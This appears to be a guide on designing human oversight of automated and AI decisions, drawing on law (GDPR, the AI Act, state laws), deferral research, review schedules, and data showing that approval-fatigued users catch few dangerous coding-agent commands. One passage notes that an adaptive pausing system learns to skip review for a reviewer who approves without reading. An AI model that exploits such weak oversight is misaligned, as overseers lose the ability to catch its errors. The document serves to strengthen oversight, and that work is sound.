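Automating a response because people are too slow also removes the time in which someone might notice that the response is wrong. In the Flash Crash, automatic precautions caused much of the harm. The regulators' joint report describes trading firms whose software stopped trading when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the situation. Pausing was sensible for each firm, but when many firms paused together, few buyers remained and some shares briefly traded for a cent.

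The trading firm Knight Capital had a worse failure on 1 August 2012. Staff had installed new software on seven of its eight servers, and incoming orders activated old code on the eighth. According to the SEC's order against the firm, 212 customer orders led the system to make about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm had not designed these as alerts and staff did not act on them.

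People did intervene once trading began. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code there too. They had to diagnose an unfamiliar fault while losing about $10 million a minute, and nuclear regulators expect operators to make mistakes in that situation.

Slower trading would have given Knight's staff more time, but it wouldn't have been practical for a firm that competed on speed. A simple, practical alternative would have been software that automatically stopped all orders once the firm's holdings passed a fixed value, whatever the cause. Staff could then have looked for the fault with no more money at risk than the limit allowed. The limit would sometimes have stopped legitimate trading and lost the firm some business.

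## Find out which decisions the law reserves for a person

The law requires a person to be involved in some decisions, even if a reviewer doesn't make the AI more accurate. It may require a person to make the decision, to be able to override the system, or only to be available if somebody appeals. These duties slow the work by very different amounts, so managers should find out which one applies to each task before they design the process.

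### When a score is the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), governs the use of personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application, but Article 22 can also cover approvals, since an approved loan has legal effects too.

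An organisation can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person get human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A lender must have a person decide every application unless one of these exceptions covers it, in which case it can answer in seconds and needs staff only for applicants who object.

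A firm might hope to comply by having an employee act on a computer's score. In one case, a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but, citing trade secrecy, not how it had weighed her data. It said that it only supplied scores and that its clients made the decisions. The German court handling her case saw a gap in her protection, according to *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023). If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it.

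The EU's Court of Justice closed the gap in December 2023. It ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the agency's clients give it "a determining role" in granting credit, according to the press release *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023). The German court still had to check whether national law contained a valid exception. Hamburg's data protection commissioner thought the ruling had consequences for AI more widely, because AI systems often prepare decisions in the same way (DataGuidance's *Hamburg*).

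An employee who signs off each case is therefore not enough if the outcome depends on the score, and a firm can't tell from the results alone whether it does. At the refund desk, the AI decides 98% of ordinary requests correctly. A careful reviewer who corrects 70% of its errors and changes no correct decisions will agree with it 98.6% of the time, while one who signs everything unread will agree 100% of the time. To show that its reviewers really decide, a firm should record what they looked at besides the score and confirm that they have the authority and time to overrule it.

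The UK has rewritten its version of the rule around this question. Under *Automated individual decision-making*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person.

### A power to override

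Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The Act's high-risk category includes many systems used in hiring, law enforcement and credit scoring. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

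Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each case, so a person on the loop can meet its requirements while the system runs at its own speed. Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list, is an exception. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities.

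The Act sets no minimum review time or share of errors that overseers must catch. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) infers from the word "effectively" that an overseer who can only stop the system doesn't meet the standard. That reading is reasonable, but overseers who can override a system may still hardly ever have time to do so. A lender must also comply with the GDPR, so having someone who could override a credit score isn't enough if Article 22 requires a person to make the decision.

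Article 14 doesn't bind anyone yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Laws that cover only adverse decisions

On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on the system must have a person corroborate the decision, and can't use the system's output if that person fails to corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

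PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* describes the California requirement as a duty to back up the decision with other evidence, such as performance reviews. The statute requires less, because the person may instead use the data that produced the output. A manager who rereads the same attendance log may spot a recording error, but if she agrees with the output, she adds little independent evidence.

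National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out that the law doesn't define "primarily relies". This matters less because an employer shown to have used an automated system for a disciplinary decision must prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. A cautious employer will therefore have a person check every case and keep a record. Dismissals are rare enough that even an hour's review of each would add little work for most employers. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, although the state can also seek punitive damages in court.

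Arizona's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in effect since July 2026, requires a health insurer's medical director to individually review any denial based on medical necessity, whether of a claim or of advance approval for treatment. The director must use independent medical judgement and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source".

An earlier House version of *House Bill 2175* (2025) would have banned insurers from using AI to deny claims on medical grounds, but the final text does not mention AI. The enacted law lets an AI recommend a denial, but it also prevents the director from simply adopting a human colleague's recommendation.

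Neither law restricts favourable decisions. An Arizona insurer can let an AI approve treatment within seconds, but it can deny treatment only as fast as its medical directors can review the requests. This protects patients from wrongful denials without delaying approvals, and it gives the insurer a reason to approve small doubtful claims. If a director's review costs $100, denying an $80 claim costs more than paying it. But patients waiting for a review have no approval either, so an insurer with too few directors can cause some of the same harm through delay.

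California's law also leaves out some adverse decisions. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, a broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2025 would have covered hiring and promotion, and would have applied to independent contractors as well as employees. An employer can therefore still let software reject a job applicant without breaking this particular law.

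### What the refund desk must do

Refunds aren't among the AI Act's high-risk uses, and the Arizona law doesn't concern them. California's law would affect the desk only as an employer. If managers used software to score reviewers and dismissed those with low scores, a person would have to corroborate each dismissal.

The GDPR is harder to apply. If the shop has customers in the EU, Article 22 covers a refusal that has legal effects or affects the customer significantly. Wrongly refusing $2,000 would probably affect many customers significantly. Refusing $40 usually wouldn't, but a lawyer could argue that it has legal effects because it concerns the customer's rights under the contract of sale. The shop might reply that automation is necessary to perform 10,000 such contracts a day, but that argument is weaker because the shop could hire clerks instead.

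Staffing depends heavily on which duty applies. Suppose the AI refuses one ordinary request in ten, one in five of those customers asks for a person, and an appeal takes no longer than a normal review. The shop also reviews all 100 large requests, following the cost rule.

| What a person must do with ordinary requests | Where the law has a similar duty | Ordinary requests examined per day | Reviewers needed for the whole desk |
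|---|---|---|---|
| Decide every request | GDPR, if no exception applies | 9,900 | 78 |
| Decide every refusal | Arizona's law on health insurers | 990 | 11.2 |
| Answer appeals | GDPR, under the contract or consent exception | 198 | 5.2 |
| Be able to override the AI | AI Act | No fixed number | 3.75, plus whoever watches the system |

These figures include no spare time for busy periods. Appeals may also take longer than other reviews because the reviewer has to hear the customer's side.

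Reviewing refusals can be worthwhile even if the law doesn't require it. If half of the 198 daily errors on ordinary requests are wrongful refusals, then 99 of the 990 refusals are wrong. That is 10%, above the 7% error rate at which an ordinary review pays for itself. Reviewing all 990 refusals would cost $1,980 and save customers about $2,770. The shop saves none of that money, so it may skip these reviews unless a law requires them.

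The managers also have to define a refusal. An AI that offers $5 on a $40 claim has refused most of it, and a rule that covers only full refusals would let such offers go out unreviewed. Reviewing refusals also doesn't catch wrongful payments, so the shop would still need its payment cap and random checks.

The simplest arrangement is to have a person decide all large requests, which the cost rule also supports. For ordinary requests, the shop could let the AI decide and give every refused customer an easy way to reach someone who can change the result. It should still get legal advice on whether Article 22 requires more.

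### Why the law reserves decisions

One reason to require a person to make a decision is to hold someone accountable for it. According to Arizona State Legislature (2025), a medical director who denies treatment must sign a written denial that explains the reason. The patient then knows who made the decision and why, and can challenge it. But signing makes the director accountable only if they could have decided otherwise.

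The right to be heard applies however accurate the system is. A customer may know something that isn't in the record, and even if she doesn't, she may be entitled to put her case to somebody who can respond. The lawyer Thomas Helbing, in *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, connects the rule with human dignity and describes it as protecting people from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision. A reviewer who silently checks every refusal in advance may catch many errors, but she doesn't give the customer a hearing. Someone who hears appeals can do so with much less delay.

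Doctors who supported the Arizona law argued in the Arizona Medical Association's *Physicians Warn of AI-driven Medical Claim Denials, Urge Legislators to Act* (2025) that denials need a physician's nuanced judgement of each patient. This argument depends partly on what AI can do, so it may become weaker as AI improves. An AI may already take in more of a long medical record than a hurried medical director does. The argument is stronger if important facts are missing from the record, or if the insurer's rule fits the patient badly and someone needs the authority to make an exception.

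### Oversight that people can't carry out

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies and argues that people are largely unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. It argues that the policies then do harm by making flawed tools seem safe enough to use. Evidence that reviewers often stop checking supports this argument, and so does the finding that a person and an AI working together tend to do worse than the better of the two does alone.

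Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before they adopt it. For catching errors, that is a better rule than simply requiring a reviewer, and an agency could gather much of the evidence with the three-way test. If legislators instead removed the duty and left the tools in use without these checks, people could be worse off. A rejected applicant would lose her right to reach a person, which has some value even if reviewers catch few errors.

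In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) make a more radical objection about police use of general-purpose AI, systems built on large language models that can attempt almost any written task. They think oversight can work for a narrow tool, such as one that scores the risk of reoffending, because the tool has a known error rate on a defined task and the officer adds context instead of redoing the calculation.

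A language model that summarises a case file takes over the officer's analysis. To find a mistake in the summary, she must already know the right analysis or work it out herself. Relins and Birks argue that the summary is redundant in the first case and saves her no work in the second. They conclude that the promised productivity is incompatible with real oversight.

This is a conceptual argument in a preprint, without new measurements, and it is most convincing about omissions. Links to the source let an officer quickly check each statement in a summary, but to find a line the AI left out, she has to read the file.

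Even then, checking can take less time than doing the whole task. Suppose she needs 40 minutes to read a file and 20 to write the summary. If the AI writes the summary and she still reads everything, she saves up to 20 minutes, a third of the time. The saving is much larger when a machine can check the work or only some outputs need review. At the refund desk, a reviewer could redo all 990 ordinary refusals from scratch and still leave 90% of ordinary requests to the AI.

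Relins and Birks would probably answer that police can't tell in advance which outputs need review. A routine incident summary may later influence whether a supervisor acts to protect a child. This is a good reason to have the supervisor check the original report when making that decision, although the check takes up some of the time saved. Their argument therefore suggests that careful users will save less time, but it doesn't rule out saving some.

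Their confidence in narrow tools also seems too high. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study could add context that the tool lacked, yet using it didn't improve their accuracy on average.

### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest person, even if that person had little control over the system. She called this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

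Chiodo and colleagues describe a crash in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but failed to classify her correctly, and it warned the safety driver with only 0.2 seconds left. The driver was looking down, allegedly at a phone, so she bore some blame. But prosecutors charged her and not the company, which had designed a job that required constant attention and almost no action.

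A law can reduce this problem by placing the duty on the organisation. The GDPR places it on whoever controls the data, the AI Act on developers and users of high-risk systems, and California on employers. Arizona's law relies on the medical director's own judgement, so it is especially important that the insurer gives the director enough time to use it.

How far a person can fairly answer for a result also depends on how the system involves her. Chiodo and colleagues model the AI as a program that can pause and put a question to a person. They call a question real only if different answers could lead to different sets of possible results, apart from stopping the program. This gives three kinds of set-up:

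| Set-up | Real questions to the person | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None; she can only stop the process | She can block the AI's payment but not change it |
| Endpoint action | One, and her answer is the result | She reads the AI's analysis and chooses what to pay |
| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly without a fixed limit | The AI asks her about the photograph, then the policy, then the amount |

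The definitions identify sham involvement, such as a program that asks many questions and ignores the answers, but they don't measure how hard the questions are. In principle, answering 20 yes-or-no questions is equivalent to choosing once from a list of about a million options, but only the questions are practical for a person.

Chiodo and colleagues consider trivial monitoring inadequate under both EU laws. They say regulators currently accept endpoint action as meaningful oversight under the GDPR, but they recommend involved interaction because a person who sees only the final output may be unable to tell whether it violates someone's rights. They focus on safety and don't count the time the questions take, which could cancel out the time the AI saves.

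They also claim that a trade-off is unavoidable. More questions reveal more about how the system reached its result but make it harder to say whose contribution caused a failure. With endpoint action, the person's contribution is clear, but the AI's reasoning may remain hidden.

The trade-off is plausible, but the model doesn't prove it is unavoidable. The program in the model always behaves the same way when it gets the same answers, so an investigator could rerun it with one answer changed and see whether the result changes. This would be harder with a real system that behaves differently from run to run, or if the changed answer led to new questions the person had never faced. Still, good records could reduce the trade-off considerably.

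If nobody can identify the cause, Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts could learn from British asbestos cases. Several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and nobody could prove which exposure caused the workers' deadly cancer. The courts made each employer pay in proportion to its share of the exposure. Dividing liability among a developer, an employer and a reviewer would avoid putting all the blame on the reviewer. But courts can estimate asbestos exposure from years of work, and they have no equally simple measure of control over an AI's decision. Records of what the reviewer saw, how long she had and what she could change would give the court some evidence of her control.

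## Choose the form of the check and where to place it

Once the refund desk's managers know which requests need a person, they must decide what that person does and when. She could approve each action, approve a plan and let the AI carry it out, or review a sample the next day. These checks take very different amounts of her time, and each misses different errors.

### Six forms of check

The table runs roughly from the slowest form to the fastest.

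| Form | What it catches | What it misses | Delay | Work it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | A harmful action, before it happens | Harm that builds up from steps that each look harmless | A wait at every action | Short jobs with serious, permanent actions |
| Approve at fixed stages | Work that is going in the wrong direction | Permanent actions between stages | A wait at each stage | Long jobs that produce drafts |
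| Approve a plan once | A misunderstood goal or a bad method | Mistakes in carrying out the plan | One wait, before the work starts | Predictable jobs that the AI carries out reliably |
| Review only deferred cases | Errors in cases the system marks as doubtful | Errors the system makes confidently | A wait for the deferred cases only | Many similar cases, a few of them hard |
| Watch, with power to stop | Trouble that develops slowly enough for a person to stop it | Fast or invisible errors | None unless the person steps in | Continuous processes with a safe way to stop |
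| Audit a sample afterwards | Common or repeated errors | Most individual errors and nearly all rare ones | None | Numerous cases with small or reversible errors |

Which form of check slows the work most can depend on the job. A system that defers half its cases to a person will usually cause more delay than one that waits once for approval of a plan.

A reviewer who approves every action sees only one step at a time, so she can miss a pattern that spans many of them. Suppose a fraudster splits a $2,000 claim into fifty claims of $40. The reviewer may approve all fifty, especially if a long run of harmless requests has dulled her attention. Someone who audits the day's payments grouped by customer would notice the pattern at once.

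Approving a plan has the opposite weakness. Suppose the shop recalls a kettle, and the AI proposes to refund everyone who bought one. A manager can judge that policy in a minute, but she can't tell from the plan whether the AI will pick the right 400 customers. She should approve the list as well, or have software compare each payment with the sales records. Software should also block any payment outside the plan until she approves a new plan. She can't rely on the AI to notice that it has left the plan, because it may have misread the plan.

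### How deferral works

Under a deferral rule, the system handles some cases itself and passes the rest to a person. The rule usually starts with a confidence score, the AI's estimate of the chance that its decision is right.

The shop has to check this score before using it. It can sort past requests into bands by score, have people carefully check a random sample from each band, and compare the error rate they find with the rate the score implies. If the AI is 95% confident about a group of requests, it should be wrong on about 5% of them. If it is wrong on 12%, it is overconfident, and a rule based on its score would skip requests that people should review.

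An overconfident score can still be useful if it ranks requests correctly, because the shop can replace the stated probability with the measured error rate for each score band. Checking 400 requests in a band where 7% are wrong would cost $800 and measure that rate to within about 2.5 percentage points.

The cost rule then sets the error-rate threshold, about 7% for ordinary requests. The system should flag requests in bands above that threshold and decide the rest itself.

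Suppose this flags 5% of ordinary requests, or 495 a day, and 20% of those are wrong. The flagged requests contain 99 of the day's 198 errors. Each review saves 0.7 × 0.20 × $40 = $5.60 and costs $2, so the desk saves $2,772 a day for $990. The reviews take 1,485 minutes a day, which requires about 3.7 more reviewers.

Flagged requests have an average error rate of 20%, but some may not be worth reviewing. If half had an error rate of 36% and the other half 4%, the average would be the same, but the shop would lose $0.88 on each review in the second half. The shop could detect this by measuring error rates in narrower bands.

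### Errors the system makes confidently

Nobody reviews the other 99 errors. Reviewers still catch 70% of the errors they see, but they see only half of the errors on ordinary requests, so the desk corrects 35% of those errors.

This share can fall without any sign in the reviewers' records. Suppose fraudsters discover a story that the AI accepts with high confidence, so it wrongly pays 200 more requests a day, and the system flags none of them. Reviewers still find the usual number of errors among the flagged requests, so their reports look normal. But the flagged requests now contain only a quarter of all the errors, and the desk loses another $8,000 a day.

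To detect this, the shop could also review 100 randomly chosen unflagged requests a day for $200. The reviewers would find about 5 errors in this sample in a normal week and about 16 in a week with the fraud. Deferral therefore needs to include a random sample.

### Allowing for the reviewer's weaknesses

A confidence threshold accounts for the AI's weaknesses but not the reviewer's. If both struggle with the same requests, the system will send the reviewer the cases she can't help with.

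Learned deferral is meant to avoid this. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a model on both the correct answers and an expert's decisions. The model can answer "defer", and training rewards that answer in cases the expert got right. The model therefore learns to defer when the expert is more likely to be right than it is.

*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) adds the cost of asking. Deferring a case costs β, plus α if the expert gets it wrong. For an ordinary refund, β is $2 and α is $40. Let p be the chance that the AI is wrong, and h the chance that the decision is still wrong after a review. Deferring is cheaper when

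40·p > 40·h + 2, or p > h + 0.05

If reviewers miss 30% of errors on every kind of request and spoil no correct decisions, h is 0.3·p and the threshold is 7% again. The two rules differ when reviewers are better at some requests than others. Suppose the AI gets 15% wrong in both a group of damage claims and a group of missing-parcel claims. Reviewers can study photographs of the damage and get only 3% of those claims wrong, so each review saves $4.80. They have no better evidence than the AI about the missing parcels and get 14% of those claims wrong, so each review saves $0.40. A confidence threshold would send both groups to reviewers, while learned deferral would send only the damage claims.

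*Predict Responsibly* (Madras et al., 2017) compared learned deferral with a model that declines cases based only on its own uncertainty, using three types of simulated decision-maker. Learned deferral gave more accurate results whatever share of cases the models passed on, and the best versions outperformed both the decision-maker and an ordinary model working alone.

A firm needs more data for learned deferral than for a threshold. It has to record people's decisions on a wide range of cases, including those that are easy for the AI, or the model can't learn how well people handle them. It also has to retrain the model when experienced reviewers leave.

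Deferral of either kind works poorly when the person and the AI each have only part of the information needed. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) illustrates this with an artificial task in which the machine sees one feature, the expert sees another, and the answer depends on both. Even a perfect rule for choosing between their answers sometimes fails, because both can be wrong. At the refund desk, the AI may know that a customer has made several similar claims, while a clerk knows that a delivery van broke down. The AI would do better to ask the clerk about the delivery than to hand her the decision.

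### Spacing the checks in a long job

A long job raises a different problem, because the reviewer has to choose moments within one piece of work instead of choosing among separate cases. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, model an AI agent that builds something in T stages without fully knowing what the person wants. She can review the work after K of those stages. Their model makes these assumptions:

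- The agent's expected error in a new stage grows with the number of stages since the last review.
- A review reduces the error in the stages since the previous review to a fraction κ of its former size.
- Later reviews cost more, because the person inspects the whole draft each time.

The best schedule minimises the remaining error plus the cost of reviewing. If reviews were free, the gaps before them should differ by at most one stage. Luo and Ding prove that when later reviews cost more, the gaps should never shrink, so reviews come close together at first and then spread out. They call this the nonuniformity principle.

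In the simplest version, the error grows by the same amount at each stage after a review, and the effort of a review is proportional to the length of the draft. A gap of d stages then contributes κ·d(d + 1)/2 to the total, while d stages after the last review contribute the full d(d + 1)/2. A review after stage s takes effort η·s, where η is the effort of inspecting one stage relative to the rate of error growth.

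A procedure for finding the best schedule starts with a review after each of the first K stages, then adds the remaining stages one at a time, each to whichever gap increases the total least. With ten stages, three reviews, κ = 0.2 and η = 0.4, it places the reviews after stages 1, 4 and 9.

| Reviews after stages | Remaining error | Cost of reviewing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 and 9 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 11.0 |
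| 2, 5 and 8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| 7, 8 and 9 | 7.0 | 9.6 | 16.6 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 28.6 | 2.4 | 31.0 |

Three reviews at the start take the least effort but give the worst total, because the agent then works through seven stages unchecked. They become the best choice only if inspecting a longer draft takes a great deal of effort, with η above 6.6 in this example.

In the model, early reviews do well only because early drafts are shorter. If the person could read just the new part each time, equally spaced reviews would be best. The model leaves out the usual argument for checking early, which is that early mistakes spoil the work built on them. Where mistakes do spread, as in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, that would be a further reason to check early.

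### Testing the schedules

Luo and Ding tested five review schedules and a version with no reviews on two ten-stage tasks. In one, an agent wrote the related-work sections of 40 research papers from their titles and abstracts. In the other, it built ten web pages. Language models played the reviewer, who could see the real section or the intended design. Language models also scored the results from 1 to 10.

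| Reviews after stages | Related work: score | Related work: text read (tokens) | Web pages: score | Web pages: reviewing load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 4.86 | 511 | 6.21 | 6 |
| 1, 3 and 6 | 4.94 | 819 | 7.74 | 10 |
| 1, 4 and 9 | 5.06 | 1,122 | 7.04 | 14 |
| 2, 5 and 8 | 5.01 | 1,180 | 7.56 | 15 |
| 7, 8 and 9 | 5.05 | 1,797 | 6.58 | 24 |

The reviewing load for web pages is simply the sum of the stage numbers, so nobody measured how long those reviews would take.

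For related work, any three reviews raised the score by about one point. The schedules differed by at most 0.2 points, which could easily be chance, but the three earliest reviews gave about 80% of the largest improvement with less than half the reading.

Timing mattered more for the web pages, but the results only partly fit the principle. Reviews after stages 1, 3 and 6 did best, and evenly spaced reviews came close. Even spacing also beat reviews after stages 1, 4 and 9, although the gaps in that schedule widen as the principle recommends. With only ten pages, the experiment can't establish which of the better schedules is best. It does give a reason not to save every review for the end, which cost the most and scored lower than spreading them out.

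### Guidance at every stage of a research project

A reviewer can also choose which stages to check by what the AI decides at each one. In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe a system of AI agents that takes a research idea through 23 stages to a finished paper. They ran it on ten machine-learning topics in seven modes. In CoPilot mode, a person guides the system at six important decisions: choosing the literature, forming hypotheses, designing the experiment, analysing the results, drafting the paper and judging its quality.

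| Where the system received guidance | Stages | Valid papers, of 10 | Average score of valid papers | Papers scoring 5 or more, of 10 started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Literature, experiment design and final quality check | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Six important decisions (CoPilot) | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Boundaries between phases | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Every stage | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |
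| Three stages up to the experiment's design | 3 | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Three stages after the experiment | 3 | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that targeted guidance works better than either full automation or approval at every stage. In one of their examples, a project comparing methods for testing models, the fully automatic run produced a paper in which all eight methods had results of zero. The system's check for invented numbers passed the paper because the experiment had produced those zeros. In the CoPilot run, the guidance was to make sure that the methods gave different results, and the final paper could compare them.

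Early and late guidance also solved different problems. Early guidance cut one project from 240 experimental conditions to a feasible 60, but it couldn't stop the finished paper from claiming too much. Those claims could be corrected with late guidance, which couldn't supply evidence the experiment hadn't produced.

The comparison is weaker evidence against frequent checks than it appears in the table. Liu and colleagues scripted the guidance in advance, so no live reviewer took part, and most of the 23 interventions in the every-stage mode were approvals without comments. We can therefore learn little from the result about an expert who gives useful comments at every stage. The number of checks is also uncertain. CoPilot could also pause at other stages, and the count in the paper's text is 19 interventions for CoPilot and 29, rather than 23, for the every-stage mode.

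The grading is also a problem. Papers received scores from 1 to 10, and a 5 counted as acceptance. In the example of the eight methods, the scores of 4 and 8 came from the system's own quality check, which is one of the stages where CoPilot receives guidance. Chance also matters with only ten topics. In a separate test without guidance, the researchers ran each topic three times and kept the best result. The average was 5.62, higher than every guided mode except CoPilot, although keeping the best of three raises the average above what a typical run would score.

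The system also has a form of deferral called SmartPause, which stops for a person when its estimated uncertainty is high. It pauses more often at stages where she has frequently overruled it and less often where she has usually approved. This saves time if she reviews carefully, but if she approves without reading, the system will learn to stop pausing for her review.

### Spending a fixed checking budget

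A firm that audits afterwards has to divide its checks among many kinds of work, often without knowing where the AI is least reliable. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study this problem for firms estimating an average for each task, such as the share of calls a support team handled badly. An AI scores every call cheaply, and people check a few to correct its estimate.

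For each task, let A be the variance that remains in people's answers after the firm has made the best use of the AI's scores. With n checks, the variance of the corrected estimate is A/n. If the firm knew A, it should make the number of checks for each task proportional to

√(w·A/c)

where w is the task's importance and c is the cost of one check. Suppose the refund desk can afford 300 checks on clothing and furniture claims, which are equally important and cost the same to check. If A is four times as large for furniture, furniture should get 200 checks and clothing 100. This makes the combined variance 10% lower than an equal split would.

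The firm doesn't know A, so Ye and colleagues' method starts with three checks on each task and estimates A from them. Each new check then goes to the task with the largest w·A/(c·n²), which measures how much one more check would reduce the total variance relative to its cost. The method raises its estimate of A for tasks with few checks, so that a task doesn't get too few checks just because its first ones happened to give a low estimate.

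In simulations with 100 tasks, the method matched the accuracy of equal allocation with up to 22.7% fewer checks. On a real survey of 68 questions, where an AI had predicted each person's answers, it needed at most 4.5% fewer. With fewer than about 1,650 checks in total, or 24 per question, equal allocation was more accurate.

The method's problems at small budgets came mainly from yes-or-no questions. When the first few answers agreed by chance, it treated the question as easy and moved on too soon. Audits face the same risk because most AI errors are rare. If 2% of decisions are wrong, three checks have a 94% chance of finding no errors. A firm should therefore start by dividing its checks equally among tasks and shift them only after each task has had a few dozen.

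The method also only measures averages. It can show the shop that furniture claims go wrong more often than clothing claims, but not which customers the AI wrongly refused.

The work on placement suggests that where a person looks matters as well as how often. The case for elaborate schedules is weaker, since evenly spread checks came close to the best result on the web pages and did best at small budgets in the survey. Most of the evidence also comes from models and benchmarks. A language model playing the reviewer has the right answer and never gets tired, and scripted guidance always arrives on time. A firm can use these results to decide which arrangements to try, but it has to measure the benefit with its own reviewers.

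The refund desk could combine several forms of check by holding the 100 large requests until a person approves them, sending the 495 flagged ordinary requests to reviewers, and auditing 100 of the rest at random. This takes 3,285 minutes a day, which is full-time work for 8.2 reviewers, or 11 if each is busy no more than 75% of the time. After paying $2,190 for the reviews, the shop would be about $7,600 a day better off than with no checks. Reviewing all 10,000 requests would leave it about $8,300 a day worse off.

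## Recognise review that has stopped working

The refund desk's plan assumes that reviewers keep catching 70% of the errors they see. That share can fall sharply with little change in the desk's records, because somebody still opens every request and clicks "approve". Review can get worse for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

### When errors are rare

The problem is older than modern AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, considered operators who watch an automated industrial process and take over if something goes wrong. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, she argued that even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Reviewers can likewise approve an output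 without taking in what it says.

Judging separate cases may be easier than watching a display. In English breast screening, readers find cancer in fewer than one woman in a hundred. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) ran a trial there with about 1.2 million women, in which the second reader went through half of the batches in the opposite order from the first. If attention faded, the two readers would tire at different cases and miss different cancers. Reversing the order made no difference to the number of cancers found, and detection didn't fall as readers worked through a batch. But these were specialists reading about 30 cases at a time, so the result may not apply to someone who approves hundreds of similar requests.

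*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on how people supervise automated systems. People became complacent, meaning they checked too little, when other tasks competed for their attention. A clerk who answers emails between refund requests is therefore more likely to check too little than one who only reviews requests.

The same review covers automation bias, which leads to two kinds of error. A reviewer may accept the AI's description of a photograph of a broken vase without opening the photograph. She may also never look for the three claims a customer made last month, because the AI's output left them out. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and beginners show the bias and that training and instructions don't prevent it, so a shop that responds to missed errors by telling its reviewers to be more careful should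 expect little improvement.

### Approval fatigue among programmers

The most detailed recent figures come from coding agents. Until August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code asked most users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that so many requests lead to approval fatigue. The newsletter Resilient Cyber quotes a company figure that users approved 93% of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* later put the figure at 97%.

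Neither figure shows that anyone was careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are harmful. A perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves 97%, but a reviewer who rejects 30 harmless requests and approves every harmful one also approves 97%. The rise from 93% is ambiguous too, because users may have become less careful or the agent may have made fewer bad requests.

A tester has to know which requests are harmful to measure whether people notice them. In one such test by Anthropic, reported on the developer site Hyrax, people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). A classifier, a model that sorts commands into safe and dangerous, caught 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

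This decline fits approval fatigue, although people who get through 50 requests in a session may have been less cautious from the start. Anthropic also used the results to justify letting the classifier replace most approvals, so an independent test would be more convincing. Still, Anthropic's test would have to be badly flawed for the true catch rate to be near 70%.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. Hyrax infers that they read plans carefully and approve individual commands by reflex. This is plausible, but a plan also gives users more to disagree with, and they may reject one because they have changed their minds about what they want.

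### Too many requests

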